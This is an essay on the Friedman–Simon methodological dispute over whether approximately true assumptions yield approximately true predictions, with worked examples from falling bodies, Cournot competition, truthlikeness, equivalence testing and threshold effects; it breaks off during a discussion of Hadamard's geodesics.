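# Whether approximately true assumptions yield approximately true predictions

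## The dispute between Friedman and Simon

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that false assumptions do not count against a theory whose predictions succeed. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, called this view the "principle of unreality" and answered it in a short comment in 1963, reprinted as Simon (2007), *Testability and Approximation*. Simon held that if real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, their consequences will be approximately correct. He called this the principle of continuity of approximation. Hausman (2007), *The Philosophy of Economics*, reprints both texts, followed by a criticism of Friedman.

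A theory's assumptions are the statements its user starts from, and its predictions are the statements about observable facts that the user derives from them. For instance, an economist who assumes that bakers know their own costs and want as much profit as they can get may derive the prediction that a tax on bread will raise its price. Friedman also allowed for predictions about past events, such as those of 1906, as long as the person making them does not yet know what happened.

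Economists rely heavily on idealizations, which are assumptions that theorists know to be false of the real case but adopt because they make the theory simpler. For example, an economist who treats wheat as infinitely divisible is idealizing, since wheat comes in grains.

Two further assumptions, profit maximization and expected-utility maximization, matter throughout the dispute. Profit maximization means choosing the action that leaves the most revenue after costs. A baker who maximizes profit keeps adding loaves until the next one would cost more to make than it would bring in. Economists call the cost of one more loaf its marginal cost and the revenue from it its marginal revenue, so the baker stops where the two are equal. Expected-utility maximization is more general and applies when outcomes are uncertain. It means choosing the option whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability,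 have the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Someone to whom every dollar is worth one unit of utility will take a coin toss for $100, which averages 50 units, over a sure $40. Friedman mentioned expected utility in a note as one way firms might rank uncertain returns, and he worded his hypothesis about firms loosely enough to cover it.

Simon himself studied people who do neither. Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by the agent's information, time and computation. Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one, as a house seller does when she accepts the first offer above her minimum.

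### Friedman's argument

Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" came out of a dispute over the baker's rule. Several economists had asked businessmen how they made decisions, and the answers did not sound like marginal calculation. Richard Lester, one of these economists, thought it would be "utterly impractical" for the manager of a plant with many processes to work out marginal costs and revenues for every input. Friedman thought such surveys were almost useless as a test, and compared them to testing a theory of longevity by asking very old people why they had lived so long.

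Friedman thought the purpose of a theory was to yield correct predictions about some class of phenomena, and to do so economically. An important hypothesis, he wrote, explains "much by little" by picking out the few circumstances that matter and ignoring the rest. It must therefore be false as a description. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, for example, would have to cover the traders' coins and credit instruments, the colour of their hair and eyes, the size of their families and the chemistry of the soil, and would be too complicated to use.

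A critic will answer that he wants only assumptions somewhat nearer the truth. Friedman anticipated this objection and asked in which respects they should be nearer. An economist can leave out the colour of businessmen's eyes but not their costs, because costs make more difference to what businesses do. Observing that eye colour and costs both vary among businessmen does not show this. Economists find it out by adding each factor to the theory and seeing whether the predictions improve. A critic who sorts assumptions into tolerable and intolerable ones is therefore already relying on predictions.

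Friedman concluded that the right question about a theory's assumptions is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that only the accuracy of the theory's predictions can answer it. Testing the assumptions and testing the predictions are therefore the same test. His main example, from physics, was a falling body. We cannot tell from the air pressure by itself whether the body is close enough to being in a vacuum.

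The phrase about purpose matters as much as the one about approximation, as Friedman's example of the American cigarette industry shows. To predict how a lasting rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices, Friedman was willing to treat the cigarette makers as perfect competitors, firms that can sell all they like at the going price but cannot change it. He expected broadly correct results. The same assumption gives a wrong prediction about the price controls of the Second World War. Costs must have risen during the war, so perfect competitors selling at the old legal price would have produced less. In fact the firms mostly kept to the legal price and produced substantially more. Friedman attributed this to each firm's wish to hold its share of the market and keep up the value of its brand. The assumption was equally false of the industry in both cases, but it was good enough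 only for the tax question.

Friedman then applied these ideas to the theory of the firm. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, although he does not. Under his hypothesis, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and had set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. He believed this partly because competition tends to remove firms that do otherwise, but mainly because economists had applied the hypothesis countless times without its implications failing. He conceded that this record was extremely hard to document.

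Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman confuses leaving something out with getting something wrong. A theory of the wheat market that doesn't mention eye colour contains no falsehood about eyes, but the assumption that managers calculate their marginal costs is false if they don't. This weakens Friedman's argument, because explaining much by little is a better reason for omissions than for falsehoods, and Lester had complained about a falsehood.

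Friedman also wrote that, in general, the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. This would be an absurd rule for building theories because, as Mäki notes, it would favour the assumption that businessmen try to maximize their losses. But Friedman added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. He also tried to put the point "less paradoxically" in the version about sufficiently good approximations, which is the version worth arguing with.

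Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, found more than 7,900 citations of the essay, but readers have never agreed on how to interpret it as a whole. Most commentators have read it as a statement of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and that one should not ask whether they are true. Others have read it as realist. Friedman's style added to the difficulty. By Hoyningen-Huene's count, he put the word "assumptions" in quotation marks about half the time, without explaining why. He also had a policy of not answering critics of the essay, so his side of the exchange with Simon has to come from the essay itself.

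### Simon's X, Y and Z

Simon spoke as a discussant at the 1962 meetings of the American Economic Association, in a session on Friedman's methodology. Simon began by boiling the theory of the firm down to three statements:

- **X:** businessmen want to make as much profit as possible.
- **Y:** businessmen can work out which course of action would bring the most profit, and they do work it out.
- **Z:** prices and quantities in the market stand at the levels that give the firms in it the most profit.

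X and Y concern the people in the market, and Z concerns the market itself. Friedman held that it does not matter if X and Y are false, provided Z is true. The economist Paul Samuelson and the philosopher Ernest Nagel had already exposed a logical fallacy in this reasoning, which is that the truth of Z does not establish X or Y, or any further conclusion that depends on them. Simon agreed, but thought everyone had been so fascinated by this fallacy that they had missed other errors.

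Simon first asked why X and Y should be the premises at all. Nagel had observed that what counts as an assumption and what counts as a conclusion depends on how one writes the theory out, but Simon thought the choice was not only a matter of presentation. People explain a market by its actors, together with what he called composition laws, which state how individual actions combine into a market result. They do so partly because individual actors feel like the simple components of a complicated thing. A more practical reason is that economists use X, Y and the composition laws to derive further conclusions about markets, such as who bears a tax, that they cannot check by direct observation. An economist who wants to rely on those conclusions has a reason to care whether X and Y are true.

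Most of Friedman's critics had not challenged his assumption that economists test Z but cannot observe X and Y. Simon called this nonsense. Nobody had ever observed whether firms occupy their profit-maximizing positions, and he could not imagine how anybody would. The observer would first have to know what the best position was, and would be no better able to discover it than the firm. The argument from competition has the same problem, because one must be able to identify the maximizers to see that only they survive.

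There was, however, a good deal of evidence about Y, and Simon judged that the vast weight of it went against Y. The comment contains no examples, but Simon (1978) gave one in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, from a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934–35. Two public agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, but they quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. The textbook answer was to shift money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They did not do this because nobody had any measure of how much good a dollar did in either use. The case does not bear on Y as worded, since these were officials and not businessmen, but it does show how an investigator can watch a decision and see whether anyone is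 equating anything at the margin. Simon said in the lecture, "We do have microscopes," meaning that researchers can follow decisions second by second if they want to.

Friedman would probably have replied to the attack on Z that nobody needs to test Z itself, since economists test its consequences, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Simon answered in 1978 that demand falls as price rises under a great many decision rules, including some quite irrational ones, as the economist Gary Becker, who favored the classical theory, had pointed out. Success with such predictions is therefore very little evidence that anyone is maximizing. This seems right, but it does not address everything Friedman cared about, since weak predictions can still be correct and useful.

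Mäki argues that no test of an assumption is direct. Even to test a claim about one manager's preferences, a researcher has to add other assumptions, work out what the manager would then do, and compare that with what the manager does. On his reading, the two camps disagree about whether data on individual managers count or only data on markets. Simon can accept this without weakening his argument much, because evidence about individual managers exists and bears on Y, and researchers can collect it without knowing how well the market predictions have done.

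Simon argued that if Z is a valid theory, it must be because it follows from true statements about the actors and true composition laws. He therefore proposed that economists observe how businessmen decide, replace the false X and Y with true statements X′ and Y′, and build a new theory of markets on those. He did not present the proposal as new, since economists and others, himself included, had been working on it for twenty years.

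### The principle

On its own, the requirement that X′ and Y′ be true seems to rule out idealizations, which physicists use constantly. Friedman had claimed the same right for economists, and Simon was not satisfied with the other speakers' replies to Friedman. Simon said that Galileo studied motion in a perfect vacuum because real conditions are sometimes close enough to a vacuum for the results to be of interest, not because vacuums are unreal.

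Simon proposed replacing the principle of unreality with the principle that "if the conditions of the real world approximate sufficiently well the assumptions" of what he called an ideal type, then "the derivations from these assumptions will be approximately correct". An ideal type is a deliberately simplified case, such as a perfect vacuum or perfect competition. He considered unreal premises "a necessary evil", which scientists accept because they too are boundedly rational and can only compute so much.

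In a note to his Nobel lecture, Simon put the objection to Friedman more sharply. He granted that it makes sense to use the simple law of falling bodies and ignore air resistance wherever the law gives a good enough answer. But he argued that in exactly those cases, the assumption of a vacuum is not wildly inaccurate. If so, the physicist's practice is no reason to praise inaccurate assumptions.

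Simon ended his comment by objecting to the use of statistical significance to judge idealizations. Statisticians call a deviation from theory significant when it is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Suppose a theory predicts a price of $1.00 and the true average is $1.01. With enough observations, the difference will be highly statistically significant, but few people who use the theory will care about a cent. They need to know whether the difference exceeds the tolerance, the largest prediction error acceptable for their purpose. Simon said that statistical method had no proper place for this idea, and that the session had identified the problem without solving it.

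### Where the two men differ

Friedman's and Simon's positions are rather similar here. Friedman asked whether a theory's assumptions are good enough approximations, while Simon asked whether real conditions approximate the assumptions well enough. Neither required assumptions to be exactly true, and both let the acceptable amount of error depend on the user's purpose. Mäki even reads Friedman as caring about the approximate truth of assumptions and treating predictive success as the indirect test of it. Simon was amused that economists who insist that businessmen maximize should themselves satisfice by accepting theories that are merely good enough.

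Friedman and Simon disagreed about the direction of the inference. Simon held that we can check how close the assumptions are to the truth before testing the predictions, and that this closeness justifies trusting the predictions. Friedman held that we can tell whether the assumptions were close enough only by finding that the predictions succeeded.

This difference matters in practice whenever a theory's predictions cannot yet be checked, as when a government is considering a new kind of tax. Friedman could point to the theory's record with similar taxes, and he acknowledged that one must sometimes rely on such indirect evidence. Simon would also want to examine the firms themselves. Hausman defends this kind of inspection by comparing a theory to a used car. Even a buyer who cares only about how the car drives should let a mechanic look under the bonnet, because a test drive is a small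 sample of how the car will be driven. Inspection is most useful when the buyer means to use the car in new conditions or when it has broken down. Hausman allows that it matters less after long experience with a car, or when a theory has a long record.

Friedman's cigarette example supports the other side here. He remarked that economists would "doubtless" have recognized in advance that the wartime firms would not behave like perfect competitors. It is hard to see how they could have done so without knowing enough about cigarette firms and the problem at hand to judge that the assumption was too inaccurate.

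Still, Simon's principle does not refute Friedman. The principle is that nearly true assumptions lead to nearly true conclusions, and it does not follow that assumptions far from the truth lead to bad predictions. Friedman's example was the leaves on a tree, which are denser where there is more sun, much as if each leaf were trying to get as much light as it could. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the predictions are good anyway because leaves grow better in the light. Y could be just as false and the market predictions could still be good. Simon can fairly reply that they would then be good for some reason other than the truth of Y, and that an economist who does not know the reason cannot tell when it will stop applying.

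The word "sufficiently" also raises a difficulty. If real conditions count as sufficiently close only when the predictions turn out right, the principle is true by definition and nobody can use it before the test. Simon would then have to judge assumptions by their predictions, as Friedman did. To avoid this, he needed a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on whether the predictions succeed, and a reason to think that a small error in the assumptions, on that measure, means a small error in the conclusions. He gives neither in his comment, relying instead on the example of the vacuum and the remark that working scientists use the principle "all the time".

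## What it means for an assumption to be approximately true

Friedman's example of a falling body is a good place to look for the measure of closeness that Simon needed, because physicists know how air affects a fall and can calculate the error.

### The falling body

A body dropped in a vacuum falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. Friedman asked what it would mean to test this formula by its assumption of a vacuum. Presumably someone would measure the air pressure, find about 15 pounds per square inch at sea level, and decide whether 15 is close enough to zero. In Hausman's reprint of the essay, Friedman calls this a foolish question. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, so the number alone can't show whether the pressure is close enough to zero.

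An air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is apparently close to zero for a compact ball dropped from a roof, since the vacuum formula gives nearly the right time, but not for a feather. A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet also departs noticeably from the formula, even though the air is thinner at that height. Friedman concluded that the only standard for calling a pressure small is whether the formula works at that pressure in the given circumstances. He even held that the vacuum assumption is false for the feather because the formula fails, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

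The ball and the feather fall through the same air, so assuming a vacuum seems no more realistic for one than for the other. This is an objection to Simon's reply that a vacuum is not an unrealistic assumption where the formula works. To answer it, Simon needs a quantity other than air pressure that is small for the ball and large for the feather.

Such a quantity exists. Air resistance on an ordinary falling object grows roughly as the square of its speed. The object speeds up until the resistance equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant terminal speed, v. At any lower speed u, the resistance is a fraction (u/v)² of the weight, so the acceleration is g(1 − u²/v²). Solving this equation gives the time to fall a height h:

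t = (v/g) · arcosh(e^(gh/v²))

Here arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. When gh/v² is small, the result is close to the vacuum time, √(2h/g), multiplied by 1 + gh/(6v²). The quantity gh/v² is half the ratio of air resistance to weight that the object would experience at the bottom if it had fallen without air resistance until then. It is dimensionless, so its size doesn't depend on the choice of units.

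The terminal speeds below are illustrative round numbers. The ball from the aeroplane has a higher one because thin air resists it less.

| Fall | Terminal speed | gh/v² | Time in a vacuum | Time in air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 m | 100 m/s | 0.02 | 2.02 s | 2.03 s |
| Ball, from 30,000 to 20,000 feet | 150 m/s | 1.3 | about 25 s | about 31 s |
| Feather, 20 m | 1 m/s | 196 | 2.02 s | about 20 s |

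The error is about 0.3 percent for the ball dropped from the roof, while the feather takes ten times as long to fall as the formula predicts. Ranking the falls by gh/v² puts them in the right order, but ranking them by air pressure does not, because the pressure is lowest for the ball dropped from the aeroplane.

So Friedman was right that we can't judge from air pressure alone whether the formula will work. But he was wrong if he meant that we can find out only by testing the formula, because someone who knows the ball's terminal speed and the height of the roof can calculate the error before dropping the ball. Simon was right that the assumption of a vacuum is nearly accurate wherever the formula works, if "nearly accurate" means that gh/v² is small.

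But gh/v² comes from a better theory, one that includes air resistance, and that theory had to be tested too. Friedman acknowledged that physicists have a more general theory of falling bodies and can use it to calculate the influence of some disturbing factors, but he added that the simple formula remains useful because the extra accuracy may not be worth the effort. An economist who wants to calculate such influences in a market needs a theory of how real firms behave, which Simon was asking for.

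*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) works through a similar case in which resistance is proportional to speed. If the body has unit mass and k is the friction coefficient, its speed after t seconds is gt − ½gkt² plus smaller terms. The vacuum formula, gt, is too high by a fraction of about kt/2. Even if k is small, the formula becomes inaccurate when the body falls for long enough.

### Numbers, rules and sentences

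The vacuum is a convenient example because it idealizes by setting a number to zero. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, thinks that idealizations typically push some quantity to an extreme such as zero or infinity, and argues that it is a mistake to read them as plain assertions. An economist who models a country as having no exports or imports may mean only that its foreign trade is negligible for the model's purpose, which can be true even if the country trades.

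Profit maximization fits this pattern less well. Mäki criticizes Friedman for comparing it to a vacuum, because assuming a vacuum removes a disturbing force. The counterpart in economics is the assumption that managers have no motives besides profit. Profit maximization itself would then correspond to gravity, the force the theory is about. A physicist can ask how large the neglected air resistance is, but an economist who doubts that managers calculate marginal costs has to compare the rule they follow with the one the theory attributes to them, and it is less clear what would make two rules close.

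Two numbers are close if the difference between them is small relative to something that matters. But a rule or law gives an answer for every case in some range, so two rules can agree in most cases and differ greatly in a few. Anyone comparing them has to choose between the largest gap, the average gap, and the gap in the most common cases. In Norton's example, the vacuum formula is very accurate for the first moments of the fall, but its error later grows without limit.

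Rules can also have nearly the same values and very different slopes. Suppose each loaf costs a baker $1 to make, and her bookkeeper rounds total costs to the nearest $10. The recorded total is never off by more than $5, which hardly matters when the total is $1,000. But according to the books, nine loaves out of ten cost nothing and the tenth costs $10. A baker who took her marginal costs from these books would make absurd decisions, even though the totals were nearly right.

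Sentences raise a further problem because they are either true or false. "Businessmen choose the most profitable course of action" is false if even one businessman doesn't. We might still call it approximately true if 99 businessmen in 100 did so, if each of them did so on 99 days in 100, or if all of them always chose something almost as profitable as the best. These conditions can affect a market differently. Customers can go elsewhere if one firm in 100 is hopeless, but not if every firm charges 1 percent too much.

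### Truthlikeness and Miller's objection

Philosophers call a statement's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, and they have tried to say in general what makes one false statement closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) begins with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The claim that there are nine is false, but much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. It is arguably also closer to the whole truth than the claim that the number is not nine, which is true but gives almost no information. If so, a scientist can have good reason to prefer a precise claim that is false over a vague one that is true.

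The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the first serious attempt at a definition. He proposed that a theory is closer to the truth than its rival if it implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without implying fewer truths. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Suppose a theory falsely implies that there are nine planets, and someone adds the truth that Jupiter is the largest. The enlarged theory also implies the new falsehood that there are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest. For similar reasons, removing a falsehood from a theory also removes a truth.

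Tichý instead proposed counting the features that a description gets right. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather gets two features right, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather gets none. The first forecast therefore counts as closer to the truth, which seems correct.

Miller objected that this ranking depends on the choice of words. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather is wrong on all three counts, because such weather is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. The forecast of cold, dry and still weather is wrong only about the temperature, so the ranking reverses. There is no logical reason to prefer the old words, even though the new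 ones look contrived, because someone who had grown up with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" could define "rainy" in the same way, as either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, made a similar argument about numerical predictions, which matters more for economics. Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, suggests thinking of the quantities as the velocities of two objects. Suppose that two runners have steady speeds of 10 and 12 kilometres per hour, and that two coaches have predicted them:

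| | Truth | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower runner (km/h) | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Faster runner (km/h) | 12 | 11.5 | 13 |
| Gap between them (km/h) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio of faster to slower | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

Coach A is closer on both speeds, but Coach B is closer on both the gap and the ratio. Anyone who knows either pair of numbers exactly can work out the other, so the two pairs carry the same information. That makes it hard to say which coach was closer to the truth.

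Some philosophers answer Miller by claiming that certain properties are more basic than others, whatever words people use. David Armstrong thought we would learn from developed science which properties are genuine. On this view, "rainy" probably names a more basic property than "Minnesotan" does. But to tell how close a theory is to the truth, a researcher would then need evidence about which properties are genuine, such as evidence about which ones enter into causal relations.

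Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Cold, rainy and windy weather differs from the truth in one respect in the first vocabulary and in every respect in the second, which he took to show that the supposed translations do not mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the uncomfortable consequence that two groups of researchers could watch what looks like the same weather and draw what look like equivalent conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

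Barnes, a philosopher of science, tried to avoid the dependence on language by asking how close a theory comes to the right causal explanation, rather than how close its statements are to the truth. This seems to me the right direction for theories that people value as explanations, but it requires an account of which causes matter and how much.

Simon's principle requires less than any of these philosophers wanted. A person using a theory wants particular predictions from it, and those determine which variable has to be accurate, so the principle doesn't require a ranking of all false theories for all purposes. Suppose the faster runner starts one kilometre behind the slower one, and we want to know when she will catch up. The correct answer is 30 minutes, which is exactly what Coach B's speeds give, while Coach A's give an hour. If instead we want to know how long the slower runner will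 take over ten kilometres, the correct answer is 60 minutes, and Coach A's 57 is closer than Coach B's 55.

Making closeness depend on the purpose, as Friedman also did, doesn't concede everything to him, because we can judge closeness before testing the prediction. In the race, we know from arithmetic that the time to catch up depends on the gap, and we can check the gap beforehand. Naming the prediction first makes Miller's objection much less of a problem, though it remains serious for anyone who calls a theory's assumptions approximately true without saying what the theory is for.

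### Idealizations that seem to have no degrees

Economists often assume that a market contains infinitely many traders, so that none of them can affect the price. It is unclear how a real market could be close to this, since a million traders are no nearer to infinity than ten. Friedman insisted that the model itself is exact, and that the demand curve facing a perfect competitor is horizontal, "not 'almost horizontal.'" He also criticized an attempt to classify markets by whether certain numbers were large or small, because its author hadn't explained how to decide.

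We can judge how close a market is to having infinitely many traders by how the prediction changes as the number of traders grows. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output while taking the output of the others as given. Suppose that identical bakers can make loaves for $1 each, that nobody would buy a loaf at $11, and that demand rises in a straight line as the price falls from there. With n bakers, the price is $1 plus $10/(n + 1), which is $2 with 9 bakers, $1.10 with 99 and $1.01 with 999. Perfect competition would give $1. The assumption of infinitely many bakers can therefore be more or less close to true, and 1/(n + 1) measures how far off it is.

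Like air pressure, the number of bakers does not measure closeness by itself. If the bakers formed a cartel, they would charge the monopoly price of $6 whether there were 9 of them or 999. The formula works only because of the other assumptions in Cournot's model about how the bakers behave.

Reasoning directly about an infinite system can also mislead. Norton distinguishes between describing a real system inexactly, which he calls "approximation", and describing an imaginary system that resembles it, which he calls "idealization". A physicist can use the vacuum formula as a rough description of a real ball or as an exact description of an imaginary ball in a vacuum. The choice hardly matters for the ball, but it can matter for infinite systems, because the infinite system may differ from all the large finite ones or may not exist.

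Norton illustrates this with simple shapes. If a ball of radius 1 is cut in half and a cylinder of the same radius is put between the halves, the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2 as the cylinder gets longer. An infinitely long cylinder has the same ratio. If the original ball is instead stretched evenly in one direction, it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid. The limiting shape is again an infinite cylinder, with a ratio of 2, but the ratio for the ellipsoids approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Treating a very long ellipsoid as an infinite cylinder would therefore give a ratio about 15 percent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further wouldn't remove the error.

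As a ball grows equally in all directions, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches zero. An infinite ball cannot exist, because every point on a ball's surface is a finite distance from its centre, but zero is still a good approximation of the ratio for very large balls. Norton also gives physical examples, such as an infinite chain of masses and springs that can start moving spontaneously, in violation of the conservation of energy, which no finite chain can do.

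It is safer for economists to work out how the price changes as the number of traders increases than to study an infinite market and assume that large markets resemble it. A calculation for n traders also gives the size of the error from treating the market as infinite, which a result about infinitely many traders does not.

Other assumptions seem to be either true or false, such as the assumption that every trader knows every price. An economist can usually introduce degrees here too, by asking what share of the traders know all the prices, or what share of the prices each trader knows. These are different ways of coming close, and the choice between them should depend on the prediction. Friedman made a similar point about how the purpose determines what a chalk mark on a blackboard counts as. A geometric line has no width, but the mark counts as a line for someone drawing a demand curve,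 a surface for someone colouring a map, and a solid for a manufacturer who wants to know how quickly people use up chalk.

### Tolerance and statistical significance

Simon complained that significance tests don't account for tolerance, and Cournot's bakers show why this matters. With 999 bakers, perfect competition predicts a price of $1.00, but the true price is $1.01.

Suppose that recorded prices scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The standard error, the typical error of a sample average, is 20 cents divided by the square root of the number of prices in the sample. With 100 prices it is 2 cents, so an observed average of $1.01 is half a standard error from the prediction, and the difference is not statistically significant. With 10,000 prices it is 0.2 cents, so the same average is five standard errors away and the test rejects the theory, even though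 the theory is equally accurate in both cases.

A significance test can also miss an error that matters. If the true price were $1.10 and an economist collected only four prices, the standard error would be 10 cents and the test would probably find no significant difference. A careless reader might conclude that the theory had passed, although a 10-cent error could matter a great deal to someone planning a bread subsidy.

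Statisticians have since developed equivalence tests, which come much closer to what Simon wanted. The investigator chooses a tolerance, say three cents, before looking at the data. She then tests two hypotheses, that the true price is at least three cents above the prediction and that it is at least three cents below. If she rejects both, she concludes that the theory is accurate to within three cents. In the usual version, she does this by checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the price lies entirely between $0.97 and $1.03.

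With 10,000 prices averaging $1.01, the interval runs from about $1.007 to $1.013, so the theory passes the equivalence test, even though an ordinary test would reject it. With 100 prices and the same average, the interval runs from about $0.98 to $1.04, so the theory fails, even though an ordinary test would not reject it. In an ordinary test, we assume the theory is exactly right until the data show otherwise, so poor data make it harder to reject, whereas in an equivalence test we assume the error is too large, so poor data make it harder for the theory to pass. Equivalence tests seem better suited to idealizations, which everyone knows from the start are not exactly right.

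The statistician cannot choose the tolerance, because it depends on what the prediction is for. An equivalence test of prices also does not show whether the assumptions behind the prediction were close to the truth. To test an assumption for equivalence, the investigator has to convert the tolerance for the prediction into a tolerance for the assumption. Physicists can do this for the falling body. If an error of 1 percent in the time of a 20-metre fall is acceptable, then gh/(6v²) must be at most 0.01, so the terminal speed v must be at least about 57 metres per second. They can measure that speed in a wind tunnel, without timing a fall. In Cournot's model, a tolerance of three cents requires at least 333 bakers. To do the same for the assumption that bakers maximize their profits, an economist would need to know how far a given error in their decisions can move the price.

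## What continuity requires and where it fails

Cournot's model of the bakers gives a formula for how far the price will be from the competitive price of $1, based on the number of bakers. Most theories don't have such a formula. Simon meant his principle to hold for them too, but whether it does depends on which of several ways we interpret it.

### Three readings of the principle

Let a stand for the conditions in the real case, a₀ for the ideal conditions that a theory assumes, and f for the rule that leads from conditions to outcomes. The theory predicts f(a₀), but what happens is f(a). Let d(a, a₀) be the distance between the real and the ideal conditions, on whatever measure of closeness suits the prediction. For n bakers, a is 1/(n + 1), a₀ is zero, and f(a) is $1 + $10a. Simon's principle could then mean any of these:

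- **Continuity at the ideal:** for every tolerance ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that |f(a) − f(a₀)| < ε whenever d(a, a₀) < δ. However small an error the user will accept, some degree of closeness is enough to secure it.
- **An error bound:** |f(a) − f(a₀)| ≤ B(d(a, a₀)), where B is a known function that shrinks to zero as the distance does. Someone who knows how far the assumptions are from the truth can say how wrong the prediction could be at worst.
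- **Steady improvement:** if d(a₁, a) < d(a₂, a), then |f(a₁) − f(a)| ≤ |f(a₂) − f(a)|. Of two sets of assumptions, the one nearer the truth never predicts worse.

The bakers satisfy all three. In general, an error bound implies continuity, but continuity doesn't give you an error bound. An economist who knows only that the price approaches $1 as bakers are added knows that some number of bakers will bring it within three cents of $1, but not whether that number is 300 or 300 million. Steady improvement is a separate claim about how two theories compare, and it doesn't guarantee that either is accurate.

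Simon's wording is closest to continuity, but his case against Friedman needs an error bound, because an economist who inspects firms has to know whether they are close enough to the theory for the prediction at hand. A critic who asks only for assumptions somewhat nearer the truth is assuming that each step nearer the truth improves the predictions.

In 1906, the French physicist and philosopher of science Pierre Duhem asked for both continuity and a bound. He held that a mathematical deduction is of no use to a physicist if it shows only that an exactly true premise has an exactly true conclusion. The physicist also needs a proof that the conclusion "remains approximately exact" when the premise is "only approximately true". Duhem also wanted physicists to "fix the limits of error which can be made in the result".

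Duhem thought physicists had to prove, for each deduction they meant to use, that nearly true premises give nearly true conclusions. He did not claim that they generally do. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, develops this demand into the condition that a conclusion drawn from a model is justified only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar models. He contrasts this condition with a principle, nearly the same as Simon's, that Bas van Fraassen attributes to the earlier philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Van Fraassen noted that this principle cannot hold for every conclusion. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had made the same reservation in 1877 about the maxim that like causes produce like effects.

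### Whether the principle is true by definition

Simon's principle is empty if "sufficiently well" only means "well enough for the prediction to come out right". Read as continuity, it requires some degree of closeness short of perfection to be enough, and it fails in cases where no such degree exists.

A careless choice of measure can make continuity empty again. If only the ideal itself counts as close to the ideal, every theory is continuous. Such a strict measure is sometimes right, and Fletcher uses it for counting the rabbits in a litter, where six does not count as close to seven. For quantities that come in degrees, such as air resistance, it would make Simon's principle true but useless. The measure therefore has to count some imperfect conditions as close to the ideal, as well as being independent of the predictions.

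*What is a Good Approximation?*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, says economists use "reasonable approximation" in two senses without noticing. They may mean that a statement is nearly true, or that everything that would follow from it is nearly true. Inferring the second from the first is Simon's principle, and the post calls the assumption behind it "totally false". This criticism is fair if someone makes the assumption about every theory, and one of the standard counterexamples comes from strategic reasoning in games. But the inference is sound for the ball dropped from a roof, and a physicist can prove it.

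### Thresholds

Continuity fails most simply when the outcome depends on reaching a threshold. Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* gives the example of a saver whose adviser recommends putting an extra $1,000 into her retirement fund. Under one policy, the government matches each dollar she contributes, up to $1,000. Under another, it adds $1,000 if she contributes at least $1,000, and nothing otherwise. If she can contribute only $900, the fund grows by $1,800 under the first policy but only $900 under the second.

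Suppose an economist assumes that savers contribute exactly what they should, and predicts that each fund will grow by $2,000. Under the second policy, the fund of a saver who is one cent short grows by only $999.99. If the economist accepts errors of up to $500, any shortfall, however small, makes the prediction miss by more than that.

This happens only at the threshold. If everyone aimed for $1,500 instead, a saver who fell $10 short would end up with just $10 less. But perfect maximizers are likely to aim for thresholds. The adviser picked $1,000 because it is the smallest contribution that earns the government's money. A theory that assumes perfect maximizers can therefore put everyone where a tiny mistake matters most.

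Averaging over many savers may or may not help. If they all aim at $1,000 and half of them fall slightly short, the average fund grows by about $1,500 instead of $2,000, however slight the shortfalls. But if contributions are spread evenly between $500 and $1,500, lowering each by a dollar pushes only one saver in a thousand below the threshold, so average growth falls by about $2.

### The bull's forehead

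Duhem's example of a useless deduction has no visible threshold. It comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 studied particles sliding without friction on surfaces that curve like a saddle. *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa* (Guillaume, 2011) reprints the passage in which Duhem pictures such a surface as the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch to infinity. The particle follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. Some geodesics circle the right horn forever, some wind around the horns and ears in complicated patterns, and others run off to infinity.

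Someone who knew the particle's starting point and direction exactly could deduce whether it would stay within a finite distance. But a physicist knows only that it starts inside a small spot and moves in a direction within a narrow range. Hadamard showed that if one path that fits this description circles the right horn forever, others go to infinity. Whichever horn or ear one picks, some of these paths escape along it.

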